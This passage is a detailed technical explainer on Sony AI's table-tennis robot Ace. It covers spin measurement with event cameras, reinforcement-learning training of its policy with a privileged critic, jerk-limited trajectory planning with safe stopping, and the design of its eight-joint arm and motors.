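A camera viewing the ball at right angles to its spin axis sees the logo for half of every turn. A camera looking along the axis may see it all the time or never, depending on which half of the ball the logo is on. Even when visible, a logo close to the axis moves very little and produces few events. Ace can't control where the logo is when an opponent hits the ball, so it has three gaze control systems that view the ball from different directions.

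All three make an estimate, and the published code uses the one with the lowest predicted uncertainty. To compare the estimates, the software has to convert them to the same coordinates. Moving a mirror also rotates the camera's view, so the spin axis of a ball with constant spin appears to change as the mirrors follow it. The software can undo this rotation using the mirrors' known angles.

Hu and colleagues checked 2,642 stretches of flight from seven elite matches and found that the logo was hidden for more than half of the flight in 2.2 per cent of them. The predicted uncertainty rises in these cases. A short gap in the measurements has little effect, because a ball's spin hardly changes in flight, so an estimate from a few milliseconds earlier is still good. Ace can return many shots even without spin measurements, because the policy can partly infer the spin from the ball's past positions.

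Conti and colleagues also used the uncertainty after the match. When they fitted their physics models, they left out flights whose spin was measured with low confidence, so that bad measurements wouldn't distort the coefficients.

### After a bounce or a stroke

An estimate from before a bounce is wrong afterwards, because friction with the table changes the spin as well as the speed. In the basic form of Conti and colleagues' bounce model, the topspin after the bounce is

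$$\omega' = \omega + \frac{3\alpha}{2r}\,(v - r\omega)$$

where *v* is the forward speed on landing, *r* is the ball's radius in metres and *α* is the friction term from the formula for the forward speed. The topspin ball in the earlier example lands with 700 rad/s and leaves the table with 585. The ball without spin, landing at the same speed, leaves with 115 rad/s of topspin. If Ace kept using the old values, it would be wrong by 115 rad/s in both cases.

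When the published code detects a bounce, it discards the old estimates and predicts the new spin with a model of the contact. It uses this prediction until the cameras have recorded enough of the ball again. For 15 milliseconds after the bounce, the network's time window still includes data from before it, so the time surface may mix the old and new spins unless the software clears it. The topspin ball moves 17 cm in that time.

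After an opponent's stroke, the code resets the estimator. Ace doesn't measure how the opponent's racket moved, and it has no data on how much grip the rubber has. Conti and colleagues have a model of racket contact, but they fitted it to Ace's own racket and rubber.

### Earlier ways of measuring spin

People mostly judge spin from the movement of the opponent's racket, according to *Table Tennis Ball Spin Estimation with an Event Camera* (Gossard, Krismer and colleagues, 2024). A robot can estimate spin in a similar way by tracking the player's body or racket, but only approximately, because the spin depends heavily on the rubber.

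Another approach is to calculate the spin from how much the Magnus force curves the ball's path. Conti and colleagues' coefficients suggest that this would be difficult at Ace's level of play. At 13.5 m/s, topspins of 340 and 620 rad/s produce the same force, so the curve can't be used to distinguish them. The curve also takes time to appear. In the first 45 milliseconds, during which the ball flies 60 cm, a ball with 700 rad/s of topspin drops only 3 mm further than one with 600 rad/s, which is about the error of a single position measurement.

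In 2020, Jonas Tebbe and colleagues compared calculating spin from the ball's path with reading it from the logo, for the robot presented in the University of Tübingen's *Table Tennis Robot*. They filmed the ball at 380 images a second and found the logo either with a neural network or by comparing the image with a plain ball. Calculating the spin from the path was more accurate than either method. The frame rate was high enough for table tennis, since the direction of spin only becomes ambiguous above 190 revolutions per second, so the difficulty was seeing the logo clearly.

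Two groups used event cameras to estimate spin in 2024. Gossard and colleagues tracked the events from the ball's logo and calculated the spin from their speed and direction, a method called optical flow. It ran in real time, but for a flying ball the mean error was 10.7 revolutions per second (67 rad/s) in the spin rate and 32.9 degrees in the spin axis. In *Event-based Ball Spin Estimation in Sports*, Nakabayashi, Higa and colleagues used contrast maximization with a flat image. In simulated data, their method gave stable estimates up to 500 revolutions per second, three times the fastest spins in table tennis, and it worked on recordings of real games.

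Two more recent papers, *Towards Ball Spin and Trajectory Analysis in Table Tennis Broadcast Videos* and its successor, *Uplifting Table Tennis* (2026), estimate spin from ordinary video of matches. The first method uses only the positions of the ball and of 13 points on the table in the image, so it needs no special camera. But it doesn't use the appearance of the ball's surface, so it has little information about corkspin.

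Kreiser and colleagues, who also work at Sony AI, used fixed event cameras to measure the ball's position and velocity 400 times a second, and a robot arm used those measurements to play rallies with people. For spin, they still filmed dotted balls with frame cameras at 200 images a second. Bi and colleagues did the same to train their predictor of the ball's path, with an average spin error of about 5 per cent. Dotted balls work well for collecting data, but at that frame rate spins above 628 rad/s remain ambiguous unless other information, such as the ball's path, rules out the false answer.

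### How accurate the measurements are

Hu and colleagues tested their methods in three settings because the true spin is unknown in the most realistic one. They began with balls on a motor, whose sensor gave the exact rate of spin, while a printed tag aligned with the motor showed the axis. The 108 recordings of table tennis balls covered topspin, sidespin and corkspin at 1,000 to 9,000 revolutions per minute, with the logo in four positions.

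| Method | Mean error in rate | Mean error in axis | Mean calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow, Gossard and colleagues | 35.2% | 37.1° | 7.7 ms |
| Optical flow, Hu and colleagues | 17.3% | 9.0° | 7.3 ms |
| Contrast maximization on a plane, Nakabayashi and colleagues | 8.2% | 5.0° | 317 ms |
| Contrast maximization on a sphere, Hu and colleagues | 1.2% | 1.5° | 37 ms |

The team that developed the winning method also ran the comparison, but it seems to have treated the older methods fairly. For example, it gave Nakabayashi and colleagues' method a better starting estimate than the random one that method normally uses. The errors don't include moments when the logo was out of sight, because the team excluded recordings with too little contrast. Baseballs, tennis balls and golf balls gave similar results, though the axis error was somewhat larger for the baseball and tennis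 ball, at about 4 degrees, which the team attributes partly to less precise alignment on the motor.

The next test shows how much the mirrors matter. Hu and colleagues put a gaze control system next to a fixed event camera with a wide-angle lens, 2 m from a machine that threw 30 dotted balls. With the gaze control system, contrast maximization on a sphere had a mean error of 2.1 per cent in the rate and 5.4 degrees in the axis, compared with the spins calculated from the dots. With the fixed camera, it failed because there were too few events on the ball. Optical flow gave answers with the fixed camera, but the axis was wrong by 60 to 89 degrees because it measured the ball's flight instead of its spin. Its errors in the rate were only 14 to 19 per cent by coincidence, because the machine's faster throws also had more spin.

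The last test used 1,050 recordings that the network hadn't seen in training. On average, its estimates differed from those of the slow search by 8.8 per cent in spin rate and 6.4 degrees in spin axis. These figures cover only the half of the estimates in which the network was most confident, so the average over all estimates must be worse. Ace may be more accurate than the figures suggest, because it chooses the most confident of three views and then refines the rate, and the test included neither step. The figures also leave out the slow search's own error, since they compare the network with the search rather than with the true spin. The errors were larger for fast spins, which were rarer in the training data.

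For a ball with 700 rad/s of topspin, 8.8 per cent is 62 rad/s. An axis error of 6.4 degrees reduces the measured topspin by less than 1 per cent, but it adds as much as 78 rad/s of sidespin or corkspin that the ball doesn't have. The refinement can't correct this error because it keeps the network's axis. False sidespin spoils the predicted flight, and false corkspin mainly spoils the predicted bounce.

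## Turning ball measurements into joint movements

During a rally, Ace's policy chooses the position and speed each of the eight joints should reach 32 milliseconds later. The FAOC planner then calculates a smooth path, called a trajectory segment, from each joint's current motion to that target. Before the robot carries out the segment, the software also plans how to stop afterwards and checks both movements for collisions.

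### What the policy receives and produces

The policy makes 31.25 decisions a second. For each one it receives 157 numbers:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The last fifteen ball positions | 45 |
| The last fifteen spin estimates | 45 |
| The times of these positions and spin estimates | 30 |
| Planned position, velocity and acceleration of each joint at the end of the current segment | 24 |
| Planned position, orientation and motion of the racket at the same moment | 10 |
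| The requested shot | 3 |

The output is 16 numbers, a target position and a target velocity for each joint.

The policy starts calculating the next movement 5 milliseconds before the current segment ends. That movement will begin where the segment ends, so the policy uses the robot's planned values for that moment instead of the joints' present positions. The software has no such plan for the ball, so the ball data are 5 milliseconds older by the time the new movement starts.

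The three numbers for the requested shot are a landing position across the width of the table, a weight for hitting that position, and a weight for spin that runs from −1 (backspin) to 1 (topspin). A separate program sets them for each shot. In the April 2025 matches against elite players, requests for strong topspin or backspin mostly produced the requested type of spin.

The policy's first layers slide small filters along the fifteen estimates, five at a time, and training determines what the filters calculate. The policy doesn't receive the ball's velocity or a prediction of its path. Many other robots use a separate program to predict the path. *From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot with a planner that fits a velocity to nine ball positions and calculates where the ball will cross a fixed vertical plane. The planner then works out how the racket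 must meet the ball there to send it to a chosen target. A neural network controls the robot's 29 joints to make that stroke, updating its commands 50 times a second.

Engineers can check each of those steps separately, but that robot always plans to hit the ball in the same plane. Ace has no fixed hitting plane, so its training also determines when it hits the ball. Dürr told Sony AI that Ace tended to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would have been better, and that this might limit its variety of shots.

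Bi and colleagues' robot arm has a design between these two. A neural network predicts the ball's position, velocity and spin at 60 future moments, up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses a few of those predictions. Engineers can improve the predictor without retraining the policy, whereas Ace's policy needs retraining to benefit from a better model of the ball. But predictions further ahead are less accurate. In the replay of 200 professional shots, a policy trained for predictions about 175 milliseconds ahead returned 92 balls, while one trained for predictions about 120 milliseconds ahead returned 117. Sony AI tested Ace on different recordings, so the return rates don't show which design is better.

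### Practising in simulation

Ace's policy learned entirely in simulation because, according to Conti and colleagues, training on the real robot would be too expensive and unsafe. Each simulated shot starts with a ball position, velocity and spin drawn from a statistical model. For the policies in the *Nature* article, 36 per cent of the shots came from models of elite players' shots, 18 per cent from models of coaches' shots and 6 per cent from models of beginners' shots. The other 40 per cent came from a model of artificial shots, which covered a wider range than the human shots.

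Sony AI also mirrored the human shots from left to right. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that Ace's arm is symmetrical and has no separate forehand and backhand, so a stroke learned on one side also works on the other.

During training, the simulator adds noise and delay to the ball data the policy receives and makes small random changes to the bounce. If the simulated delay is wrong, the policy learns the wrong timing. In Sony AI's replay tests, policies returned fewer balls when they were trained with longer delays than the real system had.

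The simulated arm has to move like the real one too. Mukai and colleagues fitted a separate model to each joint, including its delay. They aimed to keep the error at the racket below 4 mm in position and 0.003 radians (0.17 degrees) in angle, because they calculated that an angle error of that size moves the ball's landing point by 10 cm. Treating the joints separately is a simplification, since moving one joint exerts forces on the others. The team considers it reasonable because the gears and strong motor control largely suppress those forces.

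The rewards let the policy learn even from misses, because a miss earns more the closer the racket came to the ball. A hit that doesn't land on the opponent's side earns 1 point plus a bonus for coming close to the table, and a successful return earns 3 points plus bonuses for qualities such as speed, spin and accuracy. The policy loses points for turning the racket quickly at contact, probably because a small timing error would then change the racket's angle.

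Thirty programs simulate shots in parallel and store up to 2 million decisions, or almost 18 hours of play. Successful shots are rare early in training, so the software keeps extra stores for events such as hits, returns and smashes, and draws training examples from all the stores.

### A critic with better information

Sony AI trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the critic, scores the policy's actions. The score *Q* estimates the total reward that will follow an action. During training, the policy receives the simulated sensor readings *o*, while the critic receives the true state *s*, including the ball's exact position, velocity and spin. The critic can use the true state because only the policy has to work in a match.

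After each simulated action *a*, training moves the critic's score *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid o')\Big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the current step, and primes mark the next step. The discount factor *γ* = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, so a reward ten decisions away counts for about 90 per cent of its full value. The method trains two critics and uses the lower score, which keeps overestimates from building up. The last term gives a small bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring. In that term, *π* is the policy's probability of choosing an action. If the shot is over, only *r* remains.

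The policy then changes to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\ln\pi(a\mid o) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s,a) + \overline{\big(s-\hat{s}(o)\big)^2}$$

The second term favours actions that the critics score highly. The third, the added loss, is the average squared difference between the true state and *ŝ*, the policy network's reconstruction of that state from the noisy readings. To make this term small, the network has to combine the fifteen late, imperfect estimates into an accurate picture of the ball. It probably also learns this way to infer a missing spin from the ball's path. The reconstruction also gives training a direct signal about every reading, whereas the reward may depend on a single contact with the racket.

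The critic's extra information helps when the policy's readings can't distinguish two balls. For example, balls with 340 and 620 rad/s of topspin can curve equally in flight but bounce differently. If the spin measurement is missing, the policy's readings may be the same for both. Suppose a certain stroke returns the first ball but sends the second off the table. If the critic had only those readings, the stroke's results would look random, and the critic would need many shots to learn their average. A critic with the true spin can learn a separate score for each ball. The policy still has to choose one stroke for both balls, but it learns from less erratic scores.

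This confusion between different states is called aliasing. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan proved that giving the critic the true state removes the errors that aliasing causes in the critic's scores. This doesn't change the best possible policy, so the benefit is faster learning. The proof covers simple linear critics, so it supports this explanation but doesn't guarantee the same result for a large neural network.

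A critic that receives only the true state can also give the policy inaccurate feedback. How the rally continues depends partly on the policy's readings, and without them the critic cannot predict when the policy will act on a bad measurement. Lambrechts and colleagues describe earlier work proving that this biases training, and that also giving the critic the policy's past readings removes the bias. Sony AI's simplified code gives the critic true values and the policy noisy ones, so some bias is possible. It is probably small for Ace, because fifteen readings usually determine the ball's state quite well.

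The critic may not need the complete state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), Ebi, Ernst and colleagues showed that a critic can also use other information derived from the true state to train a policy without bias. In some of their tests, carefully chosen parts of the state worked better than all of it.

Sony AI had already used a critic with privileged information in GT Sophy, its program for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Dürr didn't believe this approach would work for a physical robot until he saw the results. The policy learned to combine the sensor data and anticipate the ball's path, and worked on the real robot without further training.

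### Planning the next 32 milliseconds

The policy sets targets for where the joints should be at the end of a segment, and FAOC calculates how they get there. It divides the segment's 32 milliseconds into four 8-millisecond pieces and chooses a constant jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for each piece. With constant jerk, position is a cubic function of time, so each joint's path consists of four cubic curves.

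For each joint, FAOC solves this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_3}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_0^2+u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2\right)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbf{x}_{l+1}=A\,\mathbf{x}_l+\mathbf{b}\,u_l\\
& u_{\min}\le u_l\le u_{\max},\qquad \mathbf{x}_{\min}\le\mathbf{x}_l\le\mathbf{x}_{\max}\\
& \mathbf{x}_{\text{target}}-\Delta\mathbf{x}\le\mathbf{x}_4\le\mathbf{x}_{\text{target}}+\Delta\mathbf{x}\\
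& \mathbf{x}_4\in X_\infty
\end{aligned}$$

The jerk in piece *l* is *u*<sub>l</sub>, and **x**<sub>l</sub> contains the joint's position, velocity and acceleration at the start of that piece. **x**<sub>0</sub> is the planned state at the end of the previous segment. Minimizing the squared jerks spreads changes in acceleration over the segment, which reduces vibration and strain on the motors.

The first condition is the ordinary arithmetic of motion. With *τ* = 8 ms, it becomes

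$$\begin{aligned}
p_{l+1}&=p_l+\tau v_l+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}a_l+\tfrac{\tau^3}{6}u_l\\
v_{l+1}&=v_l+\tau a_l+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}u_l\\
a_{l+1}&=a_l+\tau u_l
\end{aligned}$$

for position *p*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*. The next conditions keep the joint within its limits and bring it close enough to the target. The set *X*<sub>∞</sub> contains every state from which the joint can stay within its limits indefinitely. A joint may be inside its permitted range and still be moving too fast to stop before the end of it. If it turns at 7 rad/s and can slow down by at most 200 rad/s², it needs at least 0.12 radians to stop, so a state 0.1 radians from the end of its range is outside *X*<sub>∞</sub>.

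As an example, suppose a joint is turning steadily at 5 rad/s and should reach 7 rad/s after turning 0.192 radians (11 degrees). If it reaches no limit, meets the target exactly and may end with any acceleration, the solution is:

| Time | Jerk in the preceding 8 ms | Acceleration | Velocity | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | – | 0 rad/s² | 5.0 rad/s | 0 rad |
| 8 ms | 10,800 rad/s³ | 86 rad/s² | 5.3 rad/s | 0.041 rad |
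| 16 ms | 400 rad/s³ | 89 rad/s² | 6.0 rad/s | 0.086 rad |
| 24 ms | −4,100 rad/s³ | 57 rad/s² | 6.6 rad/s | 0.137 rad |
| 32 ms | −2,700 rad/s³ | 35 rad/s² | 7.0 rad/s | 0.192 rad |

The next segment starts with the same position, velocity and acceleration, so the joint doesn't jolt where the two meet.

FAOC samples each finished path every millisecond, which gives 32 positions per joint, and the software sends these to the motors at 1 kHz. The policy itself makes only 31.25 decisions a second. The motor command rate is probably the source of an error on Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* page, which says that the control policy "operates at a high-frequency control cycle of 1kHz". The calculation for each decision is allowed 5 milliseconds, so it couldn't run every millisecond.

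New ball measurements can change the swing only when the policy makes a decision. A ball at 20 m/s moves 64 cm between decisions and 2 cm between joint commands. Deciding more often would not necessarily help, since policies trained to make twice as many decisions a second returned fewer balls in Sony AI's tests.

### Why the robot can always stop

After planning a segment, the software plans a reset trajectory, which brings the robot from the end of the segment to a standstill. The robot stops in a posture from which the arm can easily reach the next ball, so it also uses reset trajectories to get ready between shots.

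The reset planner solves the same kind of problem as FAOC, with the same limits and 8-millisecond pieces, but the joint must end at rest and the number of pieces can vary. To stop the joint quickly, the planner searches for the fewest pieces that work. It repeatedly halves the range between a minimum, calculated by ignoring the jerk limit, and a maximum worked out in advance. Because every segment ends in *X*<sub>∞</sub>, each joint can come to rest without exceeding its limits.

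The arm could hit the table even with every joint within its limits, so the software also checks each new segment and its reset trajectory for collisions with obstacles or with the robot itself. If either one fails, the robot can follow the reset trajectory from the previous decision, which has already passed the check and begins where the current segment ends.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, give the general argument for why this always works. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. It begins a new movement only if it has already checked a way to stop afterwards, so at every later decision it can either make another safe movement or use the stop it has already checked. They demonstrated the method in simulations with up to four robot arms and on a real industrial arm. Their check also covers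 the torque in each joint, which depends on how all the joints move together.

The argument assumes that the robot follows its plan accurately and that the obstacles stay still, but a person could step into the path of a reset trajectory after the check. Mukai and colleagues report that Ace's matches therefore depart from some official rules. For example, players may not enter the robot's side of the court, and they do not change ends.

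### Retraining for professional opponents

For its matches against professionals in 2026, Sony AI enlarged both networks. The policy roughly doubled to about 4.5 million weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the critic grew about eightfold to 51.5 million. A larger policy takes longer to calculate each movement, but a larger critic slows only training, because the robot doesn't use it in matches. The company says the larger networks earned substantially more reward in training.

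Sony AI also replaced the ten policies Ace had in April 2025 with a single one. The ten were trained with different rewards, and in some games a program switched between them to vary Ace's shots. The new policy has nine skills, one for each combination of direction (left, middle or right) and spin (topspin, backspin or free choice). The requested skill is an input to several layers of the network.

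The simulated shots now also included shots from the 2025 matches and from later tests against professionals, and the simulator had better models of flight, bounce and racket contact. Faster shots left the robot less time to move, so Sony AI added a reward for getting into position early. The reward grows with the arm's dexterity at contact, meaning how freely the arm can move the racket from its posture, and with the time between the bounce and the hit. It is inversely proportional to how far the robot's base moves in that time, so moving 20 cm instead of 40 cm doubles the reward if everything else is equal. The robot can therefore earn more by moving before the bounce. Rewarding a longer wait after the bounce should also discourage the early hitting that Dürr disliked.

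Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace in April 2026, noticed that it moved into position quickly, stopped and then hit, which made its shots hard to predict. Her description fits the new reward, but Sony AI had also installed stronger motors and made ball detection faster, so it's unclear how much of the change in movement came from the reward.

The policy plays only rallies. For serves, the robot performs movements that Sony AI found in simulation and tested in advance. A planner calculates each movement from the intended contact with the ball, allowing an error of 5 mm in the racket's position and half a degree in its angle. In 2025, a genetic algorithm searched for good serves by combining and randomly changing the best ones so far. In 2026, Sony AI switched to Bayesian optimization, a method that learns to predict which serves will be good, then tries promising or unusual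 ones. The simulator also varied the toss, so fewer serves failed on the real robot. Mirroring the successful serves let Ace serve from both sides of the court.

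## The eight-joint arm

The joint commands go to a robot that Sony AI designed for table tennis. Two sliding joints form its base, and six rotating joints form the arm on top of it. Google's engineers built the system in *Robotic Table Tennis* around industrial robots, but according to Mukai and colleagues, no industrial robot on the market has the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals. When Sony AI used an industrial robot to swing a racket at high speed, the robot sometimes stopped with an alarm because it lacked the torque to overcome air resistance. In a simulation, a 20 m/s wind pushed on the racket with 5.8 newtons, more than three times the racket's weight.

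### From the base to the racket

The table lists Ace's joints in order. The gear ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for one turn of the joint.

| Joint | What it does | Gear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Slide the whole arm horizontally | – |
| J1 and J2 | Turn the plane in which the arm swings | 80:1 each |
| J3, J4 and J5 | Swing the racket within that plane | 50:1, 57.5:1 and 80:1 |
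| J6 | Tilts the racket | 20:1 |

The axes of J3, J4 and J5 are parallel, so the speeds they give the racket can add up. Suppose the arm is stretched out and the three axes are 90, 50 and 15 cm from the centre of the racket. If each joint turns at 10 rad/s, the racket moves at 9 + 5 + 1.5 = 15.5 m/s. J1 and J2 turn the plane in which these three joints move the racket, so the arm can direct this speed as required for the shot.

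A horizontal beam on the base can hold J1 above the table, which lets the racket reach the net without a longer arm. At the start of a game, the racket points away from the table. From there it can swing to either side and has a long path to gain speed over.

Ace has no second arm to toss the ball when it serves. The official rules let the referee allow one-handed serves for players who can't use both hands because of a disability, so Sony AI gave the robot a one-handed serve too. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes the serve. A feeder in a corner of the court puts a ball into a small cup on the racket's handle. The robot keeps the racket level so the ball doesn't fall out, tosses the ball with a movement adapted from recordings of people, and hits it with the same racket.

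### Why eight joints

Dürr told Reuters that a robot needs at least eight joints to play at a competitive level (Dunham, 2026). By this count, three joints put the racket in the right place, two angle it, and the other three determine how fast and how hard it hits the ball. Mukai and colleagues give the same count and say the last three set the racket's velocity.

An object's orientation in space has three angles, but a racket needs only two, which set the direction of its normal, the line at right angles to its face. The third angle turns the racket about this line, like a steering wheel. The face still points the same way, so this turn hardly affects the shot and mainly changes where the handle and the arm end up.

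The rest of the count is harder to justify, because position and velocity don't need separate joints. Every joint has both an angle and a speed. If **q** stands for the joints' positions and **q̇** for their speeds, a stroke has to satisfy

$$\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{q})=\mathbf{p}^*,\qquad \mathbf{n}(\mathbf{q})=\mathbf{n}^*,\qquad J(\mathbf{q})\,\dot{\mathbf{q}}=\mathbf{v}^*$$

at the moment of contact. The starred symbols are the racket position, normal and velocity that the shot requires. *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the racket.

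The first two equations put five conditions on **q**, and the third puts three on **q̇**. A five-joint arm has five adjustable joint positions and five adjustable joint speeds, so it can meet all eight conditions within its reach and speed limits, except in a few unfavourable postures. This leaves two speeds to spare, which could be used to stop the racket's normal from turning during contact.

Nguyen, Cancio and Kim (2025), in *High Speed Robotic Table Tennis Swinging Using Lightweight Hardware*, built a five-joint arm with a planner that sets the racket's position, orientation and velocity at the strike. The arm played topspin, flat and backspin shots with an 88 per cent success rate, and the ball left the racket at an average of 11 m/s. Five joints are therefore enough to control all the quantities in Dürr's count.

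The three extra joints give Ace a choice of postures. With five joints, the robot would have at most a few possible postures for a given racket position and normal. With eight, it can keep the racket's position and normal fixed and still vary its posture in three independent ways, for example by sliding the base while the arm compensates. It can then choose a posture that avoids the table, that it can reach in time, and that lets it produce the required racket velocity within its joint limits. This is a good reason to give a robot more than five joints if it has to hit hard all over the court, but only a comparison with similar robots that had six or seven joints could show whether eight is the minimum.

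### Choosing a resting posture

Each column of the Jacobian is the racket velocity that one joint produces when it moves at one unit of speed. A sliding joint moving at 1 m/s always moves the racket at 1 m/s in the same direction. A rotating joint's effect depends on the arm's posture, because the racket's speed is proportional to its distance from the joint's axis, and its direction is at right angles to the line between them.

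A flat arm with two rotating joints, a shoulder and an elbow, shows how much the posture matters. Its links have lengths *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub>, the shoulder is at angle *q*<sub>1</sub>, and the elbow is bent by *q*<sub>2</sub>. The Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-l_1\sin q_1-l_2\sin(q_1+q_2) & -l_2\sin(q_1+q_2)\\ l_1\cos q_1+l_2\cos(q_1+q_2) & l_2\cos(q_1+q_2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the racket's velocity when only the shoulder turns, and the second is its velocity when only the elbow turns. When the arm is straight, both columns point the same way, at right angles to the arm, so no combination of joint speeds can move the racket along the arm.

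Sony AI's engineers measure dexterity by the determinant of *JJ*<sup>T</sup>, the Jacobian multiplied by its transpose. (Ace's Jacobian has more columns than rows, so it has no determinant of its own.) For the two-joint arm, this is

$$\det(JJ^{T})=(l_1\,l_2\,\sin q_2)^2$$

If the squares of the joint speeds can add up to no more than a fixed limit, the possible racket velocities fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in three dimensions. Its area or volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. The figures below are for two 50 cm links and a limit of (10 rad/s)² on the sum of the squares.

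| Bend of the elbow | det(*JJ*<sup>T</sup>) | Top speed in the best direction | Top speed in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (straight) | 0 | 11.2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 30° | 0.016 | 10.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 90° | 0.063 | 8.1 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
| 150° | 0.016 | 5.1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

The straight arm has the highest top speed but the lowest dexterity. With the elbow at a right angle, the arm loses about a quarter of that speed but can move the racket in every direction. This is sensible while the arm waits for a shot, because the ball's path is still unknown. At contact, the racket's direction is known, and a straighter arm may be better. The determinant is also the same for bends of 30 and 150 degrees, although the arm is twice as fast in its best direction at 30.

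Ace's engineers collected postures that have a high determinant and stay within the joints' limits. The robot picks one of them as the end point of its reset trajectory. When the robot used these resting postures in matches, balls bounced farther from its base and over a wider part of the table, which gave it more room and time.

In April 2025, Ace used these postures in seven games and won five of them. It won two other games without them. The record doesn't show how much the postures helped, because Ace used them only against elite players and not against the professionals.

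### Reach, stiffness and mass

Mukai and colleagues based the robot's working area on motion-capture recordings of two advanced players. The area measures 3.6 by 3.6 m, includes half the table, and extends from 30 cm below the tabletop to 90 cm above it. In the April 2025 matches, Ace used an area 2.4 m wide and 2.3 m deep, while its opponents used one just as wide but 4.3 m deep. Ace left more than a metre of its available depth unused, probably because it hit the ball so soon after the bounce.

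An arm long enough to cover this area from a fixed base would be slow. Doubling the length of a straight link without changing its cross-section makes its end move twice as fast at the same joint speed. But it also doubles the link's weight, and giving the link the same angular acceleration takes eight times the torque. The longer link bends eight times as far under the same force at its end and vibrates at a quarter of the frequency. A thicker link would be stiffer but even heavier.

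The sliding base avoids much of this problem by carrying a shorter arm to the ball. Sony AI's Zürich office has less space, so its engineers use a base with one sliding and one rotating joint. The rotating joint can add to the racket's speed, but its axis is parallel to J1's, so the two joints load each other and need more torque for the same movement. Sony AI uses the Tokyo version, which has two sliding joints, for matches against professionals.

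Mukai and colleagues used topology optimization, in which a program calculates where a part needs material, to reduce the arm's mass without losing stiffness. They calculated the forces on each part in the worst postures, at the highest joint speeds and accelerations. Then they marked the regions that had to stay unchanged, such as the surfaces where parts join. In the remaining space, the program searched for the lightest shape whose natural frequencies stayed above a set minimum. A natural frequency is a rate at which a part vibrates after a knock, and for a given mass it rises with stiffness.

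The resulting shapes look organic and would be hard to machine. The engineers redrew them with walls thick enough to print, then checked the new designs in simulation for stress, stiffness and fatigue. They printed the arm links from Scalmalloy, an aluminium alloy, by melting metal powder with a laser.

| Part | Original mass | Optimized mass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 4 | 0.84 kg | 0.60 kg | 29% |
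| Link 3 | 2.27 kg | 1.70 kg | 25% |
| Beam of the base | 6.16 kg | 4.30 kg | 30% |
| Pedestal of the base | 6.23 kg | 4.00 kg | 36% |
| Total | 15.50 kg | 10.60 kg | 32% |

The two links account for only 0.8 kg of the 4.9 kg saved, but they were the main targets because they are far out on the arm. For the same angular acceleration, a kilogram 60 cm from a joint's axis needs nine times as much torque as a kilogram 20 cm from it. Links 1 and 2 were already close to their structural limits, so the team left them unchanged.

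In four of the six rotating joints, a belt connects the motor to the gear, so the engineers could put the motor where it adds less to the arm's inertia.

### Motors and the 2026 upgrade

Ace's motors have a combined rated power of 10.7 kW, about twenty times what its computers draw. Most of this power is for speeding up and slowing down the arm and the base. Very little goes into the racket. Accelerating a 180-gram racket to 20 m/s takes 36 joules, or 360 watts over a tenth of a second.

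Larger motors produce more torque, but they are also heavier, and the joints before them have to move the extra mass. Mukai and colleagues compared motors by calculating the torque margin, the share of the available torque that a movement leaves unused:

$$\text{margin}=\left(1-\frac{|\tau|}{\tau_{\max}(\omega)}\right)\times 100\%$$

Here *τ* is the torque the movement requires and *τ*<sub>max</sub>(*ω*) is the most the motor can supply at joint speed *ω*. This maximum depends on speed because electric motors lose torque at high speed. The team ran the calculation on joint movements recorded in games against elite players. The table gives the smallest margin for each motor with the original parts and with a proposed revision, which had larger motors for J1 and J2 and lighter plastic gears in J6.

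| Motor | Original | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 26% | 38% |
| J2 | 6% | 54% |
| J3 | 6% | 11% |
| J4 | 9% | 16% |
| J5 | 44% | 47% |
| J6 | 71% | 74% |

J2's original motor used up to 94 per cent of its available torque. The larger motor would need less than half of its torque for the same movement, so J2 can accelerate much faster. The gearbox now limits J2, and it has a margin of 41 per cent.

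Sony AI installed the larger motors but kept the steel gears in J6, because the engineers doubted that plastic ones would last. Larger motors nearer the base don't reduce the load on joints further out, so the improvement shown for J3 and J4 must come from the lighter gears, which the robot doesn't have. Those two joints therefore probably still have margins below 10 per cent, and making the strokes much faster would require changes to them as well.

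The upgrade for the 2026 matches against professionals also included two lighter parts in the base, which saved over 4 kg according to Sony AI. These must be the beam and the pedestal, because their savings in the table add up to 4.1 kg. The company says the changes let Ace play more aggressively and especially put more spin on the ball. A racket produces spin by moving across the ball as well as into it, so an arm that accelerates faster can move the racket across the ball at a higher speed by the time they make contact.

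Sony AI upgraded the hardware and retrained the policy, so it is uncertain how much of the extra spin came from the hardware. The professionals still produced more spin than the upgraded robot.

### How fast the racket moves

The engineers designed Ace for a racket speed of 20 m/s, the speed of an elite player's smash, and for a complete swing every 0.8 seconds. They had timed two players from a Japanese professional league, who hit the ball every 0.79 seconds on average in a warm-up rally and every 1.01 seconds in match rallies. The shortest interval was 0.67 seconds, so Ace has to shorten its swing in the fastest exchanges. In tests, the robot repeated full swings every 0.8 seconds and reached 22 m/s.

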